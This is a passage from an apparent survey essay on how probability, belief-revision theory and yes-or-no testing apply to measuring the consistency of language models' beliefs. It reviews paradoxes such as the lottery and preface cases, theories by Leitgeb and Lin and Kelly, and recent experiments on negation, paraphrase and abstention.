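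De Finetti conjectured that for finitely many worlds, any ordering that satisfies his conditions matches some probability function. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved him wrong. They constructed an ordering of the propositions about five worlds, $a$ to $e$, that satisfies all the conditions and includes these comparisons:

$$a \vee c \vee d \succ b \vee e \qquad\qquad a \vee e \succ c \vee d$$

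$$b \vee c \succ a \vee d \qquad\qquad d \succ a \vee c$$

If probabilities matched this ordering, the sum of the left-hand sides would exceed the sum of the right-hand sides. But both sums contain $a$, $c$ and $d$ twice and $b$ and $e$ once, so they are equal. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, describes the fault in terms of payoffs. Suppose each proposition has a ticket that pays a dollar if the proposition is true. The agent judges the four tickets on the left better than the four on the right, although the two sets pay the same total in every world.

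Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, note that with fewer than five worlds, every ordering that satisfies the conditions matches a probability function. The bakery example therefore has too few worlds to show the problem. For larger cases, they describe "cancellation conditions" that rule out all such clashes between sums. An ordering matches a probability function exactly when it satisfies all of them. A tester who checks only transitivity and quasi-additivity may therefore wrongly conclude that a model's comparisons fit some set of credences.

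Snow doesn't think this makes other orderings irrational. Suppose Mira gave her worlds probabilities of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, so that each is more probable than all the worlds below it combined. Snow shows that one can translate comparisons by such probabilities into comparisons by best worlds and back, so if either is reasonable, the other is too.

Even comparisons that match a probability function usually match many such functions. If an agent thinks only that the bakery is more likely to be open than closed, its credence that the bakery is open could be anything above 0.5. Adding comparisons with a lottery can narrow this range. If the agent thinks the bakery is more likely to be open than it is to draw a winning ticket when 79 of 100 tickets win, but less likely than when 81 win, its credence lies between 0.79 and 0.81. Other methods derive credences from choices rather than comparisons.

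### Sets of probability functions

Some agents cannot make such fine comparisons. A common approach represents such an agent's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of one. If the set contains every function that gives "open" a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, the agent considers the bakery at least as likely to be open as closed, but has no settled view on whether "open" is more likely than drawing a winning ticket when 60 of 100 tickets win. When the agent learns something, it conditionalizes every function in the set.

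Representing a credence as a set of probabilities distinguishes ignorance from belief in even odds. An agent that knows a coin is fair can have a precise credence of 0.5 in heads, while one that knows nothing about the coin can have an imprecise credence that includes every probability from 0 to 1. Variation in a language model's reported probabilities is not enough to show that its credence is imprecise, because sampling also makes its answers vary.

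Ranges also remove the need to assume that an agent has one price at which it will both buy and sell. With a range of 0.5 to 0.7, it might buy a bet on "open" for up to 0.5, sell one for at least 0.7, and decline at prices in between. Ranges can still be incoherent. As Dragonevskiy notes, they avoid a sure loss exactly when a coherent set of credences can be formed by taking one from each range. Ranges of 0.8 to 0.9 for "open" and 0.3 to 0.4 for "closed" fail this test, because even the lower ends add up to 1.1.

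Imprecise credences are harder to justify by their accuracy. Schoenfield proved that, under some plausible conditions on the measure of accuracy, for every imprecise state there is a precise one that is equally accurate in every world. If those conditions hold, accuracy alone can never require an agent to be imprecise, even when it has very little evidence. Jason Konek replies that we should not expect one measure to suit every situation. He argues that the right measure also depends on the agent's attitude to the risk of being inaccurate, and that some legitimate measures favour imprecise credences.

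## How the three formats judge the same answers

To put the same answers through all three tests, we need a rule that connects credences with yes-or-no belief. The most familiar is the Lockean thesis, which the philosopher Richard Foley named after John Locke. Under this thesis, an agent believes a proposition exactly when its credence in the proposition reaches a belief threshold $t$:

$$\text{the agent believes } A \quad \text{if and only if} \quad C(A) \ge t$$

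The threshold has to be above 0.5, because otherwise an agent with a credence of 0.5 in a claim would believe both the claim and its negation. The examples below mostly use 0.8.

### Twenty open shops

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that each of twenty shops, all in different towns, is open. The shops are unrelated, so the model treats these twenty claims as independent. Its credence that all twenty shops are open is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, so its credence that at least one is closed is about 0.88. This credence and the original twenty are all above 0.8, and the model answers yes when asked whether each of these twenty-one claims is true.

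The credences are coherent, because they come from a single division of credence among the possible worlds. But the twenty-one answers are not all true in any possible world. If all the shops are open, the last answer is false, and if any shop is closed, one of the other answers is false. Any twenty of the answers are true together in some world, so a tester could not point to a particular pair as the contradiction.

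AGM cannot represent these beliefs either, because an inconsistent belief set contains every proposition. Shear and Fitelson (2018) argue in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* that AGM must require consistency at all times, not only after a revision. Otherwise an agent with inconsistent beliefs would have to give some of them up on learning a logical truth, even though a logical truth contains no information about the world.

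Closure under entailment fails with far fewer shops than consistency does. The model's credence that two given shops are both open is 0.81, which is enough for belief, but its credence that three are all open is only 0.73, which is not. Whether the beliefs are consistent and closed also depends on the threshold. At 0.95 the model believes none of the twenty-one claims. At 0.89 it believes the twenty claims about individual shops but not the claim that at least one is closed, so its beliefs are consistent but not closed under entailment.

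This is a version of the preface paradox, which David Makinson, one of the founders of AGM, posed in 1965. An author has checked and believes every claim in her book, but writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. It is sensible for her to think so, but it means that her beliefs cannot all be true.

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, raises the same problem with a fair lottery that has exactly one winner. With five tickets, an agent has a credence of 0.8 that any given ticket will lose. At our threshold, it therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose, while being certain that one will win. The same problem arises for any threshold $t$ below 1 once there are at least $1/(1-t)$ tickets, so 100 tickets are enough for a threshold of 0.99.

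### Losing a belief to compatible news

Beliefs can also be consistent and closed at one time and still cause a conflict when the agent learns something. Let $B$ be "the bakery is open" and $E$ be "its lights are off", and suppose a model has these credences:

| World | Credence | After learning $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ and $E$ (open, lights off) | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| $B$ and not-$E$ (open, lights on) | 0.52 | 0 |
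| not-$B$ and $E$ (closed, lights off) | 0.18 | 0.375 |
| not-$B$ and not-$E$ (closed, lights on) | 0 | 0 |

The model's credence that the bakery is open is 0.82, so it believes that. Everything else it believes follows from that, so its belief set is consistent and closed. Its credence that the lights are off is 0.48, so it neither believes nor disbelieves that they are off.

The model then learns that the lights are off. By conditionalization, its credence that the bakery is open becomes $0.30/0.48 = 0.625$, which is below the threshold, so it has to drop the belief. But this evidence did not contradict anything the model believed, so AGM's Preservation postulate requires it to keep the belief. Whether the model keeps or drops the belief, it violates one of these standards, and a tester who applied that standard would mark it down.

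A higher threshold doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the threshold is 0.99, and the model's credence is 0.995 that the bakery is open and 0.1 that the lights are off. Suppose also that a closed bakery always has its lights off. If the model learns that the lights are off, its credence in "open" falls to 0.95, below the threshold.

In both versions, most of the credence in "open" comes from the world where the lights are on, and the news rules out that world. Shear and Fitelson give a similar case with an urn of ten objects: four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. Someone will draw an object at random. With a threshold of 0.85, the only thing an agent believes about the draw, apart from logical truths, is that if the object is red, it is a circle. This has a credence of 0.9, since only the red square would make it false, and 0.7 of that comes from the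 black objects. When the agent learns that the object is red, the credence falls to 2/3.

Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, argue that we can see without any calculation that Preservation gives the wrong result in such cases. Suppose we know that at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. Nogot shows us car keys and his driving licence, so we think it quite probable that he owns one, and we accept that one of the two does. Then we learn that Nogot was only pretending. Havit may still own a Ford, so the news is compatible with our belief, but we have lost our main reason for it, and it seems reasonable to suspend judgement.

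Conditionalization is usually treated as the probabilistic version of AGM revision, and a different rule, imaging, as the probabilistic version of updating, the kind of belief change that responds to a changing world. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, compared numerical and categorical theories using an adapted Lockean thesis. They interpret their results as support for this usual view, rather than for the view that conditionalization corresponds to updating.

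The disagreement is limited to some of the postulates. Shear and Fitelson prove that an agent that conditionalizes and then applies a threshold always satisfies Success, Inclusion and Extensionality, but may violate Closure, Consistency and Preservation. Inclusion holds because the agent's earlier credence in "if $E$, then $X$" is at least as high as its credence in $X$ after learning $E$. So if it believes $X$ after learning $E$, it already believed the conditional, and could have inferred $X$ from the conditional and $E$.

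Such an agent can even lose a belief by learning something it already believed, although only if its beliefs were not closed under entailment. If $X$ and $E$ both have a credence of at least $t$, then

$$C(X \mid E) \ge \frac{2t-1}{t}$$

For a threshold of 0.8, the bound is 0.75, so the credence can fall only slightly below the threshold. If the threshold is above about 0.618 (the inverse of the golden ratio), the agent never switches from believing $X$ to believing its negation in this way.

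### Giving up closure, or the link to high credence

One reply to these paradoxes keeps the Lockean thesis and allows inconsistent beliefs. Foley, whom Shear and Fitelson quote with approval, argues that a strict ban on recognisable inconsistency would push us to believe only what is certain or nearly so, because a long list of less certain beliefs gives us reason to think that one of them is false.

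Scoring beliefs by their truth supports him. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each true belief and loses 4 for each false one. If its credence in a claim is $p$, it expects to score $p - 4(1-p)$ by believing the claim, which is positive exactly when $p$ is above 0.8. The agent then expects 0.5 points from each belief that a particular shop is open, and about 0.39 from the belief that at least one is closed. It knows that at least one of its beliefs is false, but it expects to lose points by dropping any of them for the sake of consistency. Richard Pettigrew has argued, using similar methods, that an agent which insists on consistency takes epistemic risks, because it gives too much weight to the best case, in which all its beliefs are true.

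The drawback is that the agent can no longer rely on combining its beliefs. It may believe every premise of a long argument, see that the argument is valid, and still reasonably disbelieve the conclusion. Florian Steinberger argues that the case for closure is much weaker once inconsistency is allowed, since an inconsistent agent that respected closure would have to believe everything.

A tester who accepts this reply can still find fault with some yes-or-no answers. If $n$ claims cannot all be true, their chances of being false add up to at least 1, so at least one must have a credence of $1 - 1/n$ or less. At a threshold of 0.8, an agent with coherent credences cannot believe all of them if there are four or fewer. If a model accepts that the bakery is open and that an open bakery has its lights on, but denies that the lights are on, its three answers are faulty at any threshold above 2/3,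 whereas coherent credences can produce the twenty-one answers about shops at a threshold of 0.8.

Others deny that belief is high credence. Isaac Levi and Dylan Dodd have defended the simplest alternative, which is that belief requires a credence of 1. The model then has no beliefs about the individual shops or about whether the bakery is open, so both conflicts disappear. Gärdenfors proved that such an agent satisfies all six basic AGM postulates whenever it learns something it had given a credence above 0. But it believes very little, and it can never lose a belief by conditionalizing.

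A less drastic view is that no credence is high enough to guarantee belief. Someone with a lottery ticket thinks it will very probably lose, but she may not believe that it will, and she doesn't throw it away. This view handles the lottery case better than the preface case, because the author has checked her claims and has ordinary grounds for believing each of them. On this view, a model's credences do not determine what it believes, so a tester cannot replace yes-or-no questions with stated probabilities.

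### Requiring stability

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, keeps consistency and closure together with a connection to high credence, but he asks for a credence that stays high when the agent learns more. In the definition from *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, a proposition $X$ is stable for a threshold $r$ if

$$C(X \mid Y) > r \quad \text{for every } Y \text{ that is compatible with } X \text{ and has } C(Y) > 0$$

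The strongest proposition the agent believes has to be stable, and the agent also believes whatever follows from it. The agent's beliefs are then consistent and closed, and each has a credence above $r$.

With a finite list of worlds, we can check stability without going through every $Y$, because the $Y$ that lowers the credence in $X$ the most leaves only the least likely world in $X$ and all the worlds outside $X$. If $X$ has a credence below 1, it is stable exactly when its least likely world is more than $r/(1-r)$ times as likely as all the worlds outside $X$ combined. For $r = 0.8$, this factor is 4.

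In the bakery example, the less likely of the two open worlds has a credence of 0.30, and the closed worlds together have 0.18. The ratio is about 1.7, so "the bakery is open" is not stable at 0.8. No proposition with a credence below 1 is, so the model is not permitted to believe that the bakery is open even before it learns that the lights are off. At $r = 0.5$ the proposition is stable, because no compatible news can lower its credence below 0.625. The model can then believe it and keep the belief after learning that the lights are off, as AGM requires. But this counts a credence of 0.625 as belief, which our original threshold ruled out.

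The shops show how much stability can cost. Keep $r$ at 0.8 and consider one shop at a time:

| Shops on the list | Strongest stable proposition |
|---|---|
| 1 | the shop is open |
| 2 | both shops are open |
| 3 | at least one shop is open |
| 20 | at least one shop is open |

With two shops, the world where both are open has a credence of 0.81, just over 4 times the remaining 0.19. With three, the world where all are open has a credence of 0.73, less than 3 times the rest, and no weaker stable proposition entails that any particular shop is open. A model that believed the first two shops were open would therefore have to give up both beliefs when someone added a third shop to the list, even though the third shop is unrelated to the first two and the model's credences about them haven't changed.

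In *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, Rott (2017) argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. According to Douven and Rott, he calculated how likely a random set of credences is to produce an informative belief set under several theories, and argued that Lin and Kelly's theory does much better than Leitgeb's. A possible compromise is to treat stability as a matter of degree. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) do this in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, where they measure stability in twelve models.

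### Ranking answers by their odds

Lin and Kelly want a rule for revising categorical beliefs that always gives the same result as conditionalizing credences first and then working out what to believe. They call this tracking. An agent with such a rule could reason with its beliefs alone.

They show that no choice of thresholds achieves this. Suppose a lottery has three tickets, which win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the threshold is 3/4. The agent believes that ticket 2 will lose and that ticket 3 will lose, and infers that ticket 1 will win. Then it learns that someone has withdrawn ticket 3. The probability that ticket 1 wins rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the agent stops believing that ticket 1 will win, because its credence that ticket 2 will lose has fallen to 2/3, below the threshold.

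Setting different thresholds for different propositions can prevent this, but an agent may then believe that ticket 2 will lose after learning that ticket 3 wins, and also after learning that ticket 3 loses, yet not believe it beforehand. Lin and Kelly prove that with three or more tickets, every combination of thresholds below 1 leads to one problem or the other.

Their own rule uses odds. The agent considers the possible answers to a question, such as which world is the actual one, and ranks one answer above another only if it is more than $t$ times as likely:

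$$H_i \text{ ranks above } H_j \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \frac{C(H_i)}{C(H_j)} > t$$

An agent with ordinal beliefs believes that the true answer is one with no other answer ranked above it. When it learns something, it rules out the answers that are incompatible with the new information and applies the same rule to the rest. Yoav Shoham proposed this form of revision in 1987.

In the bakery example with $t = 2$, "open, lights on" (0.52) ranks above "closed, lights off" (0.18) because it is about 2.9 times as likely. "Open, lights off" (0.30) is too close to both to rank above or below either. No world ranks above the two open worlds, so the model believes that the bakery is open. When it learns that the lights are off, it rules out "open, lights on", the only world that ranked above "closed, lights off". The remaining two worlds are too close to rank, so the model becomes undecided.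 Conditionalization gives the same result because it doesn't change the odds between the remaining worlds.

Under the odds rule, one world can tie with a second, and the second with a third, without the first tying with the third. This happens when each difference is too small to count but the two together are large enough. An ordering of the kind in Grove's theorem cannot reproduce this pattern, because it requires the first and third worlds to tie as well.

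Lin and Kelly also prove that, for a question with at least three answers, no sensible rule that tracks conditionalization can satisfy both Inclusion and Preservation. By "sensible" they mean that the rule never produces contradictory beliefs, accepts each answer over some range of credences, and leaves several answers open over some other range. It must also continue to accept an answer it has accepted as the credences move straight towards certainty in that answer. These requirements are weak, so the theorem is strong evidence that AGM and conditionalization cannot be combined without giving up something in one of them. The odds rule satisfies Inclusion but not Preservation.

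This rule has problems too. Shear and Fitelson point out that it allows belief in propositions with arbitrarily low credence, and that its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Both happen with the twenty shops. If the question is exactly which shops are open, the most likely answer is that all of them are. Its credence is only 0.12, but this is at least nine times that of any other answer, so at $t = 2$ the model counts as believing that all twenty are open. If the question is just whether any shop is closed, the same credences give odds of about 7 to 1 that one is, so the model counts as believing that instead. To apply the rule, a tester would have to know which question the model was answering, and a prompt that lists twenty shops doesn't specify that.

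### Consistent answers with incoherent numbers

Answers can also pass the yes-or-no test and fail the numerical one. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.82 that the bakery is open, 0.85 that its lights are on and 0.90 that it is open with its lights on. With a belief threshold of 0.8, the model believes all three. These beliefs pass the yes-or-no test because they can all be true together and include the conjunction that follows from the first two. But the model's credences are incoherent, because a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. An ordering test would also catch the fault, since the model ranks the conjunction above each part, even though the conjunction entails both.

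Some faults appear only in the numerical format. The model in the Dutch book example, with credences of 0.9 in "open" and 0.3 in "not open", believes that the bakery is open and doesn't believe that it is closed. Its ranking of the two is also acceptable, because coherent credences such as 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same order.

| Answers | As a belief set | As an ordering or revision | As credences |
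|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty shops open, at least one closed | inconsistent | AGM allows no such starting point | coherent |
| "Open" dropped on learning that the lights are off | consistent before and after | violates Preservation | correct by conditionalization |
| "Open" 0.82, "lights on" 0.85, both 0.90 | consistent | ranks a conjunction above its parts | incoherent |
| "Open" 0.9, "not open" 0.3 | consistent | acceptable | incoherent |

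Exact coherence is a demanding standard for any set of measured numbers. Dies and colleagues looked for it in probabilities read from models' internal states, using a version of probability with a third value besides true and false. They found that it was uncommon, but that small adjustments were usually enough to restore it. Errors of this size don't affect the result of a yes-or-no test unless they move a claim across the threshold.

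### From numbers to orderings to sets

A tester can turn credences into an ordering of worlds by ranking the worlds from most to least likely. This discards the distances between them. Compare the model from the bakery example with a second model that ranks the worlds in the same order:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Open, lights on | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Open, lights off | 0.30 | 0.42 |
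| Closed, lights off | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| "Open" before the news | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| "Open" after learning that the lights are off | 0.625 | 0.84 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the two models have the same belief set as well as the same ranking. But when they learn that the lights are off, the first has to stop believing that the bakery is open and the second doesn't. Neither the belief set nor the ranking of worlds is enough to predict this. The ranking also doesn't always determine which of two propositions is more likely. The first model assigns a higher probability to the lights being on than off, while the second assigns both the same probability.

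The odds rule preserves the difference between these two models. At $t = 2$, the second model ranks both open worlds above the closed one, so it keeps its belief when "open, lights on" is crossed out. But Lin and Kelly count only 19 possible orderings of this type for three answers, or 13 if we use Grove's orderings instead, while credence can be divided among the answers in infinitely many ways.

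Turning an ordering into a belief set also discards the ranking. With three worlds, only seven belief sets are possible, one for each non-empty set of worlds. According to Freund and Lehmann, a basic assumption of AGM is that a belief set has no further structure and that no belief in it is stronger than another. A belief set therefore doesn't distinguish a claim that barely reached the threshold from a logical truth.

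Orderings can also contain information that ordinary credences lack, because they can rank worlds that all have a credence of 0. A tester who wants this part of the ordering has to measure it separately, since the credences leave those worlds tied.

Many credences produce the same ordering, and many orderings produce the same belief set, so a tester can't infer a model's credences from yes-or-no answers without an extra assumption. For example, the tester could assume that the model divides its credence evenly among the worlds it hasn't ruled out. If the tester knows only that the model believes the bakery is open, this assumption gives 0.5 to each of the two worlds where it is open and 0 to the worlds where it is closed. The tester would then predict that the model will be certain the bakery is open after learning that the lights are off, but the correct credence is 0.625 for the first model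 and 0.84 for the second.

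## Experiments with yes-or-no questions

The most direct test of categorical belief is to ask a model yes-or-no questions and check whether its answers can all be true. Most experiments follow the same steps:

1. The tester chooses a finite list of propositions and the logical constraints that connect them.
2. The tester asks about each proposition in a fresh context, so that the model can't make its answers agree by reading what it wrote earlier.
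3. The tester codes yes as belief, no as disbelief and "I don't know" as suspension of judgement.
4. The tester checks the coded answers against the constraints and counts the violations.

For a proposition and its negation, there are nine possible pairs of answers:

| "Is it true that the bakery is open?" | "Is it true that the bakery is not open?" | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | belief |
| no | yes | disbelief |
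| don't know | don't know | suspension |
| yes | yes | contradiction |
| no | no | contradiction |
| yes or no | don't know | failure to infer |
| don't know | yes or no | failure to infer |

If the tester doesn't offer "I don't know", only four pairs of answers remain, and two of them are contradictory. A model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would then contradict itself half the time.

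### Rewording and negation

For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. They asked five models to answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". Changing a question to the passive voice made little difference. The models answered both versions correctly in at least 94% of the families.

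GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five answers right in only 60.3% of families. The best model, o4-mini, did so in 96.9%. Gu and Chen call a family consistent only if every answer in it is correct, so these figures do not measure contradiction directly. A model would fail a family if it had a stable false belief or wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to even one question.

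*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports separately how often a paraphrase turns a correct answer into a wrong one, how often it does the reverse, and how often a set of paraphrases gets at least two different answers. The last figure is the most relevant to consistency because it is the only one that doesn't depend on whether the answers are true.

In Gu and Chen's tests of simple negation, GPT-5.4 answered both a question and its negated version correctly in 98.6% of families, so it contradicted itself in at most 1.4%. GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself in at most 5.4%.

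Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found far more contradictions. They took 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions with background passages, and defined three labels for each item, exactly one of which applies. For a pair of sentences, the labels are that the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked the model whether it applied and whether it did not, which produced 480 pairs of questions. They ran Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode off and counted as its answer whichever of "yes" and "no" was more probable as its first word. The model answered no to both questions in 196 of the 480 pairs.

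One reason for the difference is that the material was harder. People who had labelled the same sentence pairs often disagreed. But the method of reading off the answer also mattered. When Li and colleagues had the same model write down probabilities for yes and no, the two answers fell on the same side of 0.5 in only 57 pairs, and the errors leaned towards yes. The rate of contradiction fell from about 42% to 12% with the same weights and questions, so neither rate can simply be the amount of contradiction in the model's beliefs.

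*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with open questions. A model that answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain should give a different answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?". The eight models repeated between 37 and 71% of their originally correct answers under negation, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. Taken literally, answering "Madrid" to both questions means that Madrid both is and isn't the capital. But in the six open models, repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. We would expect the opposite if the contradictions came from weak or divided beliefs.

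Earlier models also failed on yes-or-no questions about simple facts. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), reports that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

### Implication and larger sets

Gu and Chen tested implication by replacing a conditional with its contrapositive. For example, "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which is logically equivalent. GPT-5.4-mini answered both versions correctly in 72.4% of families, and in 94.5% with high reasoning effort. The other models scored between 93% and 99%.

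Some contradictions only show up in sets of three or more answers. Cheng and colleagues describe an older question-answering model, Macaw, which answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?". Any two of these answers can be true together, so checking only pairs would miss the contradiction. The three answers contradict each other only if "a bird has wings" means that every bird does. If it means that birds normally have wings, a magpie could be an exception.

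Larger sets can also help distinguish a connected belief from a memorised sentence. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tests a model on a fact and then, in separate prompts, on related "neighbour" facts, such as other attributes of the same thing. If the answers are independent, each correct one raises the odds that the model has connected knowledge of the subject. Suppose a model with such knowledge gets each neighbour right with probability 0.9, and a model that has only memorised the original fact does so with probability 0.4. Four correct answers then multiply the odds by $(0.9/0.4)^4$, or about 26. Because this method counts correct answers, a model with coherent but false beliefs about the subject would score badly.

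### Entailment from supplied premises

Many consistency tests put premises in the prompt and ask what follows from them. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, used 204 problems from FOLIO, a logic benchmark. They asked four small open models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, whether the premises entail a conclusion $\varphi$ and whether they entail its negation. If $p(\varphi)$ is the probability of a yes to the question about $\varphi$, the violation is

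$$v = \max(0,\; p(\varphi) + p(\neg\varphi) - 1)$$

Qwen2.5-3B had an average violation of 0.025, but gave a definite verdict on only 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama-1.1B gave a definite verdict on 79.4% and violated the constraint on every problem. Mohammad and Hasan conclude that a model can look coherent just by not giving definite verdicts.

They treat a low probability of yes to both questions as abstention, which is not always fair. It is contradictory to deny both that the bakery is open and that it is not open. But if the premises don't settle whether it is open, it is correct to deny that they entail either claim. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also used 204 FOLIO problems, and its figures imply that the premises leave 69 of the conclusions unsettled. A perfect reasoner would therefore reach a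 definite verdict on only about two thirds of the problems.

These experiments test reasoning, not what the model believes about the subject of the premises. Suppose a prompt states that every bakery in Paris closes on Tuesdays and that today is Tuesday. A model can correctly answer "yes" when asked whether it follows that a certain Paris bakery is closed, even if it believes the first premise is false. If it answers "no", it has made a logical mistake, but this doesn't show that it has conflicting beliefs about the bakery.

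The only belief at issue is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If it follows, it follows in every possible world, so a set of possible worlds can represent the mistake no better than a wrong multiplication. Most of Gu and Chen's questions also include premises, so their results are mainly about reasoning. The exception is their questions about nested negation, some of which are about common knowledge, such as whether cats are mammals.

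### The same question in different contexts

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, treat a model as a mixture of views rather than as one coherent believer. Each view $v$ makes every basic proposition true or false and has a probability $P(v)$. The probability that a statement $f$ entails a statement $g$ is then 1 minus the total probability of the views where $f$ is true and $g$ is false:

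$$P(f \models g) = 1 - \sum_{v:\, f \text{ true},\ g \text{ false}} P(v)$$

Wu and colleagues measure how much a model's answers shift when the context changes. They don't estimate the probabilities of the views, because they consider this an ill-defined problem. Before a question, they add a sentence that is on topic but has no bearing on the answer. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they note that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They drew 30 answers per question with and without such sentences from 16 models on six benchmarks, and studied ten more models on one of the six. Their score, cross-contextual consistency, is 1 minus a normalised distance between the two distributions of answers.

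Stable answers were more often correct. On arithmetic word problems, the new score was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time. For agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, the figure was 86%. On high-school statistics questions, the new score's figure was only 60%, where chance is 50%.

Most of these questions were not yes-or-no questions, and the score measures shifts in answers rather than logical contradictions. If a model says half the time that the bakery is open, whether or not a sentence is added, its score is perfect even though its answers often conflict. Wu and colleagues also pool the answers from all the added sentences, so the score can't distinguish a model that wavers in every context from one that is certain of different answers in different contexts. The results therefore don't show that a model contains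 several views, but they do show that a tester who uses only one context may mistake a fragile answer for a settled one.

### Contradictory answers without contradictory beliefs

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. A model with the same tendency might answer yes to both "Is the bakery open?" and "Is the bakery closed?". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-4o, for this tendency with questions about legal texts. Braun first offered the models two options, such as "valid" and "void", and then turned the first option into a yes-or-no question. In English, the yes-or-no version produced 31 to 203% more answers against the first option, depending on the model. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

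Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means in context. However, the answers to "Do you disagree that...?", where "no" supports the first option, suggest another interpretation. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 when given two options, but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,476 times. The other four models shifted in the same direction. The models may therefore have leaned towards rejecting the statement in the question, rather than towards a particular word. On either interpretation, a tendency to say "yes" does not explain the results.

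Misread negation better explains some contradictions. Gu and Chen asked questions such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?". GPT-5.4 got all five answers right in only half of the question families with nested negations, but in 94% of them with high reasoning effort. Reasoning more plausibly helped the model parse the questions than changed its underlying beliefs.

Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four open models to find out why they repeated the same answer after "not" was added. When the models succeeded, "not" weakened the retrieval of the original answer and strengthened some favoured alternative of the same type, such as another city. When the weakening was too small, the models gave the original answer again. This explains why they were more likely to repeat confident answers, and it doesn't require the model to believe that Madrid is not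 the capital of Spain.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that a question containing a negation may also encourage a model to agree with the questioner, and recommends frames such as "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?". Li and colleagues used "Is it true that..." for the same reason. They also asked about two labels at once ("Is it true that the label is either neutral or contradiction?") instead of using "not". Judged by the first word of its answers, Qwen3.8-27B was still too reluctant to say yes, so misreading "not" cannot explain all of its double denials.

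A model may also be guessing. If it answers yes to "open" with probability 0.8 and yes to "not open" with probability 0.2, these probabilities are consistent because they sum to 1. But if a tester asks each question once, both answers will be yes with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ and both will be no with the same probability, so the answers will conflict 32% of the time. Repeating each question would reveal this. Setting the temperature to 0, as Gu and Chen did where they could, makes the answers more repeatable, but it can also make a guess look like a firm answer.

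Finally, the two questions may have reached the model in different contexts, such as system prompts with different dates. Wu and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence can shift the answer even if the facts are the same. A tester can limit this effect by changing only the proposition, then repeating the whole test in other contexts. Answers that change because a user objects are a separate issue, involving social pressure.

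### Coding "I don't know"

A forced choice between yes and no hides suspended judgement. A model with no view about the bakery may answer no to both questions because it has no better option. Adding an option such as "I don't know" lets the model report that it has no view, but a model that does have a view may also choose it.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when three models could answer "Unknown" to true-or-false reasoning problems, they did so 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. Many of the "Unknown" answers replaced correct ones. The same option made little difference on multiple-choice questions.

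Huang and colleagues distinguish between problems where "unknown" is correct and those where the premises settle the answer. On the second kind, GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" 41.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 72.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues told the models not to show their reasoning, so these rates may overstate the problem. But more reasoning doesn't always help. On 250 questions about "all" and "some", Gu and Chen found that GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" five times without reasoning and 119 times with high reasoning effort. The share of question families with all five answers correct fell from 92% to 20%. Most of this drop can be explained without assuming that the model believes contradictory things.

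The extra option can also draw models away from the right answer in clear cases when the questions are about a story. *MuSeToM* (2026) tested four models on 90 short items about whether a character had changed a belief. When the text contained a cue that the belief had changed, the models recognised the change 76.7% of the time with two options, but 59.2% of the time when they could also answer that there was too little information. When the cue was misleading, wrong reports of a change fell less, from 41.7% to 35.0%.

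An "I don't know" may express suspended judgement, caution about the task or a failure to work out the answer. It is safer to ask each question both with and without "I don't know" as an option. If the model answers yes both times, the tester can record this as belief. If it answers yes only when forced to choose, it leans towards yes but may not believe it. Dies and colleagues treat "neither" as a separate state, and let a shift from "true" to "neither" count as a weakening of the original belief.

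*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 80 questions about cause and effect with four sets of answer options: yes and no, true and false, their Chinese equivalents, and A and B. With every set, the model's answers were much less accurate than a probe reading its activations, so changing the labels was not enough to close the gap.

### Whether a yes expresses a belief

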